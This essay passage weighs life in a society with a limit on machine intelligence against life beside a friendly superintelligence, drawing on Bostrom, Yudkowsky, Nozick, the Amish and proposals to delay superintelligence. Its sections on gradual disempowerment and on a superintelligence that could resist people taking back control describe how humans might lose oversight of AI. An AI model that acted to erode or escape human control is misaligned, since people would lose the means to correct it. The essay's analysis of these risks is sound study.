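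Yudkowsky wants people to grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life, and then decide what kinds of beings should fill the galaxy. He does not defend a permanent limit on intelligence, and new people might start out as Minds or have temperaments that let them live happily beside greater ones. Until people make that decision, he would keep other superintelligences off their "playing field". He would still build one superintelligence, if possible one that is not conscious, so that it would not be a new character in the story.

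The machine could help the surgeon by holding back and letting people do things for themselves. Such restraint is easy to defend when someone is learning the piano, but much harder when a patient may die. Making the machine unconscious would not help her, because it would still save more patients than she could.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

One reader replied that people need the Minds for protection. Human societies have always contained some people who want power and glory, and such people have destroyed many civilisations. This is a good reason to want powerful protection, but protecting people from conquest doesn't require answering all their questions or running their cities. Yudkowsky's unconscious superintelligence might be able to protect them. The bounded society would have to rely on human police, courts and armies, which people who want power can also capture.

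Another reader objected to gradual growth on the grounds that, among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately, and everyone else will then be living beside a Mind again, as in the Culture. Yudkowsky replied that a single world authority could separate people who grow too fast from everyone else, or slow down their experience of time. For example, if one person doubles her abilities every year and her neighbours double theirs every ten years, the authority could run her mind at a tenth of normal speed. Her abilities would then grow at the same rate as theirs by the calendar, but she would live through only one year for every ten of theirs. A later participant objected that people care a lot about how fast they run, and that such a rule would divide society by speed. The rule also requires people to give up some control of their own lives so that others can go on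 making a difference.

A third reader said he would never be a main character himself, so he didn't see why he should care whether the main characters were human. Very few people today affect history, but many are indispensable to a child, a patient or a small firm, and Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if we apply it to them. An ordinary soldier in Narnia isn't a main character, but without Aslan the army might need him. This also counts against another participant's proposal to create new people with little interest in status so that everyone alive now could feel impressive, because the new people might admire existing people without needing them for anything.

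Somebody else pointed out that calling a plumber to fix a broken tap doesn't make us feel that our lives have lost meaning. So people care about doing some things themselves but not others. Yudkowsky admitted that, on questions of ultimate value, he could do little more than share the mental images behind his preferences. His essay is therefore most persuasive to readers who already find Aslan's presence annoying.

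### Living without work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would be left for them to do. He calls this a post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review, explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work. In deep redundancy, they also make most unpaid effort unnecessary. For example, nanobots could exercise your body while you sleep, brain editing could replace study, and robots might be better than you at bringing up your children.

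Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is a fairly superficial problem. People could solve it with a culture that taught them to enjoy the arts, sport, nature and conversation. The problem could also arise outside the post-singularity society. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he said that people could in principle get most of the same benefits without advanced AI by writing separate software for each task, though he thinks this would be much harder than building one AI that can learn them all. The bounded society has automated much of its work, since its people work only a little.

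Studies of unemployment suggest that losing work could be worse than Bostrom thinks. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) used annual surveys that followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but on average it did not fully return to its old level even after they found new ones. The researchers compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so the result doesn't simply reflect unhappy people being more likely to lose their jobs. But the people who lost their jobs also lost income and standing while most of their neighbours kept working.

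Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) separated the effect of lacking work from the shame of lacking it by studying unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became more satisfied with their lives. The researchers concluded that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what society expects. If nobody were expected to have a job, most of that harm might disappear.

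A small amount of work may also be enough to benefit mental health. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) analysed surveys of 71,113 working-age people in Britain between 2009 and 2018. When people without jobs started working up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. This is encouraging for the bounded society. But healthier people may find it easier to get a job, and even a short job today gives people a status it might not give them if machines did nearly everything.

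None of these studies can show what happens when everyone in a society stops working, because their participants all lived among people with jobs. The studies also measure satisfaction and mental health, not agency, so they could miss what a contented pensioner may have lost if nobody needs her.

### Bostrom's five defences

Deep redundancy is harder to answer. According to The Independent, Bostrom offers what he calls "five rings of defence" against it. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. He thinks it might turn out to be the most important good of all. The second is experience, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding a deep truth. The third is absorbing activity, which people value for its own sake.

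The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, illustrates a modest version of such a life with an English aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and ends the day with a Jane Austen novel. He does nothing important but is probably happy. Like Fischer, Bostrom thinks simple pleasures can be repeated, so a cup of tea may be as good at 200 as it was at 100.

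These three defences make life pleasant and interesting, but they don't give anyone a reason to make an effort. Bostrom finds that reason in artificial purposes, which people set themselves. For example, a golfer wants to get a ball into 18 holes using only a club. She could carry the ball to each hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Because the goal includes a rule about how to reach it, no machine can reach it for her.

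Bostrom's last defence is that some purposes need a particular person. If you care about a friend's wishes and your friend wants you to do something yourself, you have a reason to do it that no machine can take over. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, gave the example of a wedding speech. The couple might be disappointed with an excellent speech if they learned that their friend had an AI write it. Bostrom thinks many traditions work the same way, since people can't keep up a ritual by building robots to perform it. He also expects people to notice subtler reasons for acting, such as honouring their ancestors, once urgent needs no longer take up their attention.

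| Defence | Could the bounded society offer it? | Does anyone else need your effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Yes, though perhaps less intense | No |
| Experience | Yes, within the human range | No |
| Absorbing activity | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Artificial purposes | Yes | Usually only teammates and opponents |
| Purposes that need a particular person | Yes | Yes, if someone really wants it from you |

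### Climbing Everest

Alexander uses Mount Everest to illustrate both artificial purposes and purposes that need a particular person. A woman in the post-singularity society could ask a machine to put her on the summit, but she wants to get there on foot. This artificial purpose would easily survive, since people have kept climbing Everest even after a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. She would still need strength and patience, and the achievement would be her own.

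But it would matter very little to anyone else. The climb might also be less of an achievement if machines could rescue her from any fall. Bostrom briefly suggests places without such help, but whether people could bind themselves to living without it is a question about freedom.

Alexander imagines a friend who gives the climber a purpose only she can fulfil by promising to be sad unless she climbs. She now makes a difference to her friend, but Alexander finds the arrangement gimmicky, and he is right, because the friend creates a problem so that she can solve it. If the friend's happiness is normally ten, his promise lowers it to five and her climb brings it back to ten, so he ends up no better off than if he had never made the promise.

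Suppose instead that her father, before he died, asked her to carry his ashes to the summit. He didn't invent the wish to keep her busy, and a robot could not fulfil it for her. This purpose is as real in the post-singularity society as it is today, so deep redundancy cannot be complete. Alexander wonders whether such purposes could let people make an original contribution that affects many lives. They probably could not, but as he says, most people don't make such a contribution now.

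A few such requests would not fill 1,400 years, and they depend on people still wanting things from one another. Greenberg mentioned a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him, although some of her friends would rather talk to an AI. Bostrom expects artificial companions to become better company than many humans. If he is right, people will have fewer purposes of this kind. This could also happen in the bounded society, because a good companion doesn't need to be superintelligent.

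### Games against better players

Alexander also doubts that sport would stay interesting. If scientists could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would mostly test who had followed the best plan without missing a session. Among people with artificial bodies, whoever had the best body would win.

Go is a good source of evidence because its players have lived with a superior machine for a decade. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Human play improved significantly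 after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became better.

So a superior machine doesn't have to make people give up or stop inventing. But the study compares periods before and after, so other changes in training may have contributed. The researchers also judged the moves with a program similar to the ones players learn from, so copying the machines would raise a player's score. The study doesn't measure whether players enjoy the game as much. At least one player, Lee, felt the loss that Yudkowsky describes. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat.

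Go players also live in a world where many other tasks still require people, so a player who finds the game pointless can take up something else. The evidence therefore applies more directly to the bounded society, whose programs each work in a single field, than to one with a superintelligence.

### Whether such a life would have meaning

Some people would find a life of games and rituals pointless however much they enjoyed it. According to Hammerton, Bostrom responds to this concern by discussing the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a fully meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Nobody can meet this condition if human effort is entirely redundant. Bostrom replies that a person could still be virtuous, and could love and appreciate the good things around her.

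One answer is that we admire people more for helping others than for merely approving of help. But the value of helping is no reason to preserve the need for it, just as the value of courage is no reason to preserve disease. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if the lives of people in the Culture are worth living only because they rescue others, those lives will lose their value once nobody needs rescuing.

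Bostrom also proposes his own theory, on which a meaningful life needs a purpose that takes up much of a person's time and energy and reaches beyond her everyday concerns. She doesn't have to produce anything good herself. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh meaning against pleasure and beauty, which we need to know to tell whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in another.

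A simple calculation supports Hammerton. Suppose meaning accounts for a share *m* of the value of a year in the bounded society, and enjoyment for the rest. If the post-singularity society doubled enjoyment but removed all meaning, a year there would be worth 2(1 − *m*) as much, which is an improvement only if *m* is below 50%. If we also account for lifespans of 1,400 years in the post-singularity society and 110 in the bounded one, the longer life is worth more unless *m* is above about 96%. But this assumes the two goods can be added. If a life's value is instead its enjoyment multiplied by its meaning, a life without meaning is worth nothing, however long and pleasant it is.

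The answer therefore depends on how goods combine as well as on how much of each there is. Adding them seems closer to what most people believe, since few would say that a happy afternoon with no purpose was worth nothing. Even on Metz's theory, meaning would not fall to zero, because a daughter who fulfils her father's last wish produces some value.

### Depending on machines

Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people most of the time, and agrees with Bostrom that people should welcome its end. But he thinks automating the rest of life threatens human flourishing. Machines can block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention, and manipulate or dominate them. They can also turn people into moral patients, who passively receive benefits instead of bringing about change themselves.

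Danaher considers two remedies. People could become cyborgs, merging with machines to stay relevant, which resembles Yudkowsky's gradual growth. Or they could spend their lives in virtual worlds that machines maintain. He prefers virtual worlds because he thinks the cyborg option has serious practical and ethical risks. He also argues that much of what we call real life is already virtual. A virtual world need not be an experience machine, so it could restore achievement and let people steer their own lives, but somebody else would run the outside world.

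None of Danaher's five threats requires superintelligence. A recommendation system can monopolise attention without being good at anything else. In an earlier paper, *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, he argued that robots would reduce people's ability and willingness to act as responsible moral agents. In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, the philosopher Berman Chan replied that Danaher had assumed, without enough support, that AI will be friendly rather than destroy people, and that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on it too much for motivation and personal decisions. The first assumption is true by definition in the post-singularity society.

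Some evidence from medicine suggests that doctors may become dependent on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without the system, or 22.4%.

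The drop suggests that the doctors had become less skilled or less attentive when they worked alone. But the study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. The doctors were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations including those with AI. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period, so something else had probably changed as well. The study was also too short to show whether the loss would last, and it measured a visual skill rather than the moral agency that Danaher worries about.

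Go players got better with AI and the doctors may have got worse, perhaps because the two groups used it differently. A professional Go player can study with a program but must play matches without it. The doctors had help during the examination, so they had less reason to keep looking carefully. A society could therefore require people to practise regularly without their tools.

Such practice would be more important in the bounded society. Its people have to direct the machines and notice their mistakes, which they can't do if they have forgotten how the work is done. In the post-singularity society, someone who loses a skill has lost an achievement, but nobody is likely to be harmed as a result.

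### How control could pass from people

In his review *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson doubts that people would stay in charge long enough to face Bostrom's question. He calls it quite unlikely that creatures like us would long remain rich, at peace and in full control of a world filled with far more capable beings. People could lose that control without a war or a rebellion.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary people could lose influence. Economies, states and cultures now need people to run them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers, so ordinary people have influence even when those in power don't care about them. As AI replaces human labour and thought, those in power have less reason to listen. For instance, a government that gets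 most of its revenue by taxing AI companies doesn't depend on its citizens' work.

Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and a fifth of its workers go on strike. Output falls by very roughly 12%, which no government can ignore. If wages make up only 5% of income, the same strike cuts output by about 1%.

Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others too. Companies with economic power can influence culture and politics, and changes in culture affect what people buy and vote for. They argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible. It could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, because each firm or ministry might have a good reason to replace its own people.

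One of Yudkowsky's readers hoped that trade would keep humans useful, since a country that is worse at making everything can still gain by specialising. Another reader explained when this fails. Suppose one unit of resources lets a Mind make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and lets a human make one of either. With two units, two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If Minds are cheap to build, whoever owns the resources will give both units to Minds, and the human will have no work.

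*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, offers a guess that this danger is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims. It argues that people may be able to deal with the problems as they appear. It also argues that handing decisions to AI that shares our aims could be very good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control could even be a grave mistake.

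The last argument is strong if we care only about results. The Culture is kinder and better run than any human state, and its people might be foolish to take over from the Minds. But they would still have lost their share in controlling society, which matters to anyone who values that share for its own sake. How serious the loss is depends largely on whether people can reverse the decision to hand over control. Passengers who let a pilot fly the plane still control their lives, because they chose the destination and can take the train next time, but citizens who can never take back a decision have given up some of that control.

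The hope that people will deal with problems as they appear also assumes that they will still have the power to do so. Good AI advisers would probably warn them if asked, but a warning is of little use to people if no government needs to please them. It would be safer to settle ownership, voting rights and taxation while most people still have some bargaining power.

### Whether the bounded society escapes

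Gradual disempowerment can happen even in a society without superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI improves step by step and replaces people, and in the bounded society tools already do nearly all the work. By definition, humans direct those tools, but there may be few such humans. If a few thousand people direct the machines that grow food, print news and guard buildings, everyone else could be as powerless as they would be beside a superintelligence, and perhaps treated worse.

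Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison, because their governments can also get rich without much help from their citizens. Michael Ross (2001) examined data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to cause authoritarian rule. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a state no longer needs its people's labour. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, while a state with capable machines may not need them.

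The bounded society could keep some of this protection by spreading control of its tools among many people, giving every citizen a share in owning them, and keeping weapons under human control. These measures would make it somewhat less efficient, so, like limits on copying uploads, they would probably need agreements with other countries as well as good laws at home.

The bounded society has one clear advantage over the post-singularity society. If an elite with powerful tools takes control, its members are still human and can make mistakes, quarrel or die. People have overthrown such rulers before. Nobody could take control back from a superintelligence that resisted, so people there would depend on it continuing to act in their interest. People in the bounded society would depend on one another, and on enough of them still knowing how to run things without the machines.

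## Freedom of choice with and without a limit on intelligence

Some people would rather depend on fallible human neighbours than on a kind machine, while others would gladly choose the machine. A post-singularity society might be able to please both by setting land aside for anyone who wants to live as people do in the bounded society. The bounded society can't do the same in return. This suggests an argument for the singularity that doesn't rely on any particular theory of wellbeing:

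1. A post-singularity society could let anyone live as they would in the bounded society.
2. Having more options never makes anyone worse off.
3. So the post-singularity society is at least as good for everyone as the bounded society.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, pictures such a society as a waiting room with four doors. One door leads to a world like today's but without evils such as disease, hunger and violence, and another to a life of constant pleasure. The other two lead to worlds of ambitious art, games and science, and in one of these people have learned to suffer less. Everyone picks a door and decides how they will later reconsider their choice, and anyone can design a new world and add it to the list. Karnofsky finds none of the four worlds satisfying by itself, but finds the waiting room somewhat satisfying.

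### Living by permission

A reserve could have the same houses, jobs and hospitals as the bounded society, but it would last only as long as the minds outside allowed it to. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this kind of dependence is itself a loss of freedom. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes but isn't free, because his master could stop him at any time without answering to anyone. On Pettit's view, which he calls freedom as non-domination, people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with their choices, however unlikely anyone is to use it.

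By Pettit's standard, people in the reserve are not free even if the superintelligence outside is friendly. His critics Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere. If the master will almost certainly leave the slave alone, the slave has lost very little freedom by their measure. They could say the same of people in the reserve, since the superintelligence is friendly by assumption.

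Pettit's view is persuasive when applied to human masters partly because they change their minds, so a slave has to keep flattering them. This concern would not apply to a superintelligence that wanted no flattery and never changed its aims. But if its designers had been wrong about what people need, nobody in the reserve could correct the mistake.

The bounded society has a similar problem, because whoever enforces its limit has power over everyone else. Pettit accepts such power if the people subject to it control it, for example by contesting laws in court and voting officials out. Citizens can control human enforcers in these ways, but not a superintelligence. The bounded society is therefore freer if it is democratic, but not if a dictatorship enforces the limit.

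### When the easy way is always open

People in a reserve would also know that most of their efforts were optional. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Harmful Options* describes a computer game in which a side corridor bypasses every enemy and leads straight to the goal, with all the rewards of having fought. The player never uses the corridor but can always see it, which Yudkowsky suspects would spoil the game. One reader, who plays *Skyrim* on its harder settings because he finds them more satisfying, reported feeling tempted to make the game easier after every difficult battle.

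A surgeon in the reserve would have a worse version of this problem, because her patients could use the corridor too. If a patient is likely to die on her operating table and a machine across the border could save him, she can hardly ask him to stay for the sake of her career.

People could try to close the corridor by binding themselves in advance. A climber might ask the machines never to rescue her, then fall and beg for help. If the machines save her, the danger was never real, and if they don't, they let someone die who is asking to live. A compromise would be a border that opens a month after anyone asks to leave, which would let out people who had tired of the reserve but would be too slow to save someone hanging from a cliff.

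This arrangement is defensible for adults who understood the rule when they entered, but much harder to defend for their children, who never agreed to it. If the machines rescued only the children, parents would still know that help was available in the cases they cared about most.

Karnofsky offers another solution, in which someone entering one of his worlds can choose to forget the waiting room and find themselves back in it after ten years. Those who do remember it can't reliably convince the others that it exists. Forgetting would hide the waiting room, but people would then be wrong about the world they live in, which was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing the experience machine. It would also require considerable control over people's memories, and Karnofsky says the idea relies especially on digital people.

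### Nozick's framework

The best defence of such reserves comes from the last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick doubts that any one community could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. He therefore proposes a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and make their own rules, even very strict ones, as long as members may always leave.

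He reaches this through a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, and everyone in it can do the same and move to the world they create. Most worlds would soon lose their inhabitants. The stable ones would be those whose members can't think of another stable world they would rather live in. Real communities could approach this result by competing for members, while a central authority protects the right to leave and stops communities from attacking one another.

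The framework permits the reserve, because a community can forbid technologies that are legal elsewhere. Nozick also acknowledges that real communities, unlike his imagined worlds, would interfere with each other and be hard to move between, and that some might keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He thinks somebody must make sure children learn what else is available.

People may leave a community only because others are leaving. In a village of 100 households, one might leave whatever happened, another once one had gone, a third once two had gone, and so on. The whole village would empty, although the other 99 households would have stayed if the first had. Nearly everyone wanted to live there with their neighbours, so the village differs from a community nobody wants to live in, which Nozick could say should close. Members could prevent the collapse by promising to stay for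 a number of years, though this would limit their freedom to leave.

A greater difficulty is that one community could overpower another. Nozick welcomes people who want to live out their own ideal and people who want to persuade others to share it, but not those who would force it on everyone. A person who wants no superintelligence anywhere seems to belong to the last group. Yet she may object only to her neighbours having something that could overpower her, as she might object to a private army next door, and not to how they live. Nozick's framework works if no community can dominate the rest, or if the central authority is strong enough to prevent it. In a post-singularity society, that authority would presumably be a superintelligence, so the reserve would still depend on its permission.

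### How an extra option can do harm

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin questioned the argument's other premise in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). He criticized John Rawls, among others, who argued that people choosing principles for a just society would want the most extensive liberty possible, since nobody has to use a liberty they don't want. According to *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012), Dworkin replied that everyone else gets the liberty too. A person can therefore have good reason to object to a liberty they never use.

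In *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, Annegarn applies Dworkin's points to parents who could enhance their children. Parents would have to spend time on the decision and worry about it. They would become responsible for traits that used to be a matter of luck, and relatives might press them to choose as everyone else does. The new option could also change the old ones. In Dworkin's example, if the law lets people work on the Sabbath, nobody can rest that day knowing that everyone else is resting too.

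The Sabbath example counts against the claim that a reserve could offer everything the bounded society does. Once superintelligence exists, nobody can live in a world without it. Each society therefore offers something that the other cannot. We usually give little weight to wishes about how strangers live, such as a wish that nobody practised another religion. The wish for a world without superintelligence deserves more weight because it also concerns a person's own security and whether anyone needs their work.

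Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, builds on another point of Dworkin's. If I invite you to dinner, you can come or refuse, but you can no longer be absent without having refused. Velleman argues that, similarly, a general right to euthanasia would mean that the very ill could no longer go on living by default, because others could ask them to justify it. He assumes that patients always choose what is best for them, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake.

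In the reserve, Velleman's point applies to dying. A man who dies at 140 in the bounded society has reached the end of his life. A 140-year-old man in the reserve could cross the border and live for many more centuries, so his daughter may ask why he won't. Even if he has good reasons, he has to give them, and she may not forgive him. This is a real drawback of having the option, but it doesn't show that the option should not exist. Some people today refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds and have painful arguments with their families, and nobody concludes that a world without transfusions would be better.

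Extra options do the most harm when rivals take them. Suppose two students compete for one university place that is worth 100 to each. They are equally good, so each can expect 50. A new treatment's price and side effects together take away 20, and a treated student always beats an untreated one. The table shows what one student can expect.

| | Her rival refuses the treatment | Her rival takes it |
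|---|---|---|
| She refuses it | 50 | 0 |
| She takes it | 80 | 30 |

She and her rival are each better off taking the treatment, whatever the other does, so both take it and each ends up with 30 instead of 50. Neither has made a mistake, and there is still only one place. Steroids in sport work in much the same way. Annegarn cites the phrase "free choice under pressure" for the position of an athlete who can refuse the drugs only by giving up goals she has worked towards for years.

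The result depends on what the treatment does besides helping a student beat the rival. If it also improves each student's life by *b*, perhaps by making them healthier, both end up with 30 + *b*. They are worse off than before only if *b* is less than the 20 they each lose by taking the treatment. Greater intelligence might bring large benefits of this kind, such as understanding and better health, so rivalry alone doesn't make enhancement bad. But someone who shares Agar's doubts about radical enhancement may think *b* is small or even negative for them.

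More choice can therefore make everyone worse off, though it may still usually be better. Schmidt (2025) defends something close to this weaker claim in *Do we have too much choice?* He points out that Dworkin's cases show particular people being worse off for a time. Choice could still be good for whole societies, because people differ in what they want, change their minds over the years and learn from one another's experiments.

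Schmidt also examines the psychological evidence that too much choice makes people unhappy. A review of 50 experiments found that the average effect was almost zero, with some studies finding harm and others a benefit. A later review suggested that having many options causes trouble when the decision is difficult, the options are complex and people are unsure what they want. Choosing what kind of mind to have would meet all of these conditions. Most of the experiments were about shopping, so their average result gives little reason to expect that this choice would be harmless.

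Schmidt mainly claims that more choice would be valuable even far beyond what well-off people in rich countries have today. He accepts that a person with almost unlimited options might gain little from a hundred more. People in the bounded society already have far more options than we do. But the singularity would add different kinds of options, such as living for centuries or having a greater mind, and each could lead to many others. Schmidt's reasons for valuing choice therefore still favour the post-singularity society, provided that its people keep their other freedoms.

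### The Amish

Communities can avoid harmful rivalry by refusing an option together. The Amish, a Christian group with about 400,000 members in North America, have done this for more than a century. Each church district of roughly 20 to 40 families has its own mostly unwritten rules. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members meet to reaffirm the rules or discuss changes, and they try to reach near-unanimity before going ahead.

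The Amish judge a technology largely by what it would do to the community, and often separate using it from owning it. Most may ride in a car but not own one, because car owners would drive away from their neighbours. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the churches banned telephones from homes in the early twentieth century and later tolerated shared ones in sheds. People could then call a doctor without phone chats at home replacing visits. The bounded society could make similar distinctions, for instance by letting doctors consult a powerful program that nobody may keep at home.

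The Amish rules protect farmers less well against competition from outsiders. If every Amish farmer in a district ploughs with horses, none of them loses his land to another who has a tractor. But outsiders with tractors still compete for the same land, and as its price rose, many Amish families moved from farming into small businesses.

By the usual estimate, about 85% of Amish children join the church as adults. The population still grows quickly because couples have six or seven children on average. If couples have *n* children and a share *r* of them stay, each generation is *nr*/2 times the size of the one before, or about 2.6 times for six children and 85% staying. A reserve with the same retention rate but two children per couple would shrink by 15% each generation, leaving about a fifth of its population after ten generations. To stay the same size, it would need about 2.35 children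 per couple or newcomers from outside.

A reserve might not keep as many as 85%. Most Amish children leave school at about 14, which makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere, and baptised members who leave may be shunned by their families. A freer community would presumably lose more people. Young Amish people today also wouldn't live thirteen times as long if they left. But life in the reserve would be much more comfortable than life on an Amish farm, so comfort would be less of a reason to leave.

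The evidence on Amish life satisfaction is limited. In a 2004 review, the psychologists Ed Diener and Martin Seligman listed average scores for several groups on a seven-point scale. A group of Amish people in Pennsylvania scored 5.8, the same as some of the richest Americans, while one in Illinois scored 4.9, about the same as students from many countries. A general sample of Swedes scored 5.6. These figures suggest that people can be satisfied while refusing much of modern technology. But the Amish samples were small and did not include people who had left, and people whose religion values contentment may be reluctant to complain.

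The Amish also need the state's permission to live as they do. Wisconsin fined three Amish fathers five dollars each for keeping their children out of high school, but in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force them to send their children. Pettit would see this as progress, because the fathers no longer depended on an official's goodwill and had a right that a court would enforce against the government. A reserve would need an equivalent right, but no independent court could enforce it against a superintelligence. Justice William Douglas complained in a partial dissent that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted, and the same complaint would apply to a reserve that raised children to die at 140.

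### Proposals to ban or delay superintelligence

The bounded society avoids these problems by preventing superintelligence from existing, but to do that it must restrict what everyone may build. Several groups have proposed such restrictions, mainly because they worry that superintelligence could kill or enslave people, rather than because they think life beside a friendly one would be worse. Their proposals are therefore better evidence of what a limit would require than of who wants to live under one.

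Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would gather advanced computer chips in monitored sites. They suggest forbidding anyone to keep more than about eight of the best 2024 chips outside those sites. The treaty would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful or efficient AI methods, and countries would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre. Most people would never notice the limit on chips, but the ban on publishing would restrict what scientists may say.

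*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People would keep the safe AI programs they already have.

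The much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures. The Statement doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the prohibition.

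The most detailed timetable is in *AI 2040* (July 2026), subtitled "Plan A", by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about AI. It describes what the group thinks should happen rather than what it expects. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance.

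Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan but speaks for himself, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' electricity use, and would expect to find 98.5% of them. These chips, and all new ones, would go to data centres that both countries can audit. Companies would keep training AI, but under a capability limit that rises at the same pace for both countries. In the mid-2030s the limit would stop rising at about the level of the greatest human experts, and people would use these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

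| Proposal | What it restricts | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Chips outside monitored sites, and AI research | No date, though Bostrom thinks they want superintelligence eventually |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | When development can go on without catastrophic risk |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
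| Plan A | Almost all AI chips, under a rising ceiling | About 2040 in the scenario |

None of these proposals includes a permanent limit. Plan A sets a date, and the others set conditions or leave the end open. If nobody ever met the conditions, the Statement and the draft agreement would keep society without superintelligence indefinitely, even though their supporters did not ask for that.

Opinion polls don't show demand for a permanent limit either. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, taken shortly before the Statement appeared. According to Fortune (2025), 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's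 president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that 95% includes anyone who was unsure or wanted only mild regulation.

With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on the 64% is only about two percentage points. The wording is a greater concern, since an organisation that campaigns for a ban commissioned the survey. Many people would agree that nobody should sell a new drug until it is provably safe, but that doesn't mean they would rather the drug never existed. The survey is good evidence that Americans want caution, but it doesn't show whether they would choose the bounded society over a friendly superintelligence.

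### What it takes to keep a limit

A limit on intelligence takes away more freedom the more closely people must be watched to enforce it. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it. Physicists would have drawn one in the twentieth century if they had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

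If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a society of ten billion would have 10,000 such people. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss ten. To catch practically everyone, Bostrom suggests, a society might have to make people wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, so that software could look for dangerous behaviour and alert human officers. He recognises that a government could easily abuse this. He claims only that if such a technology can be discovered, a civilisation may need very effective policing and global government to survive it.

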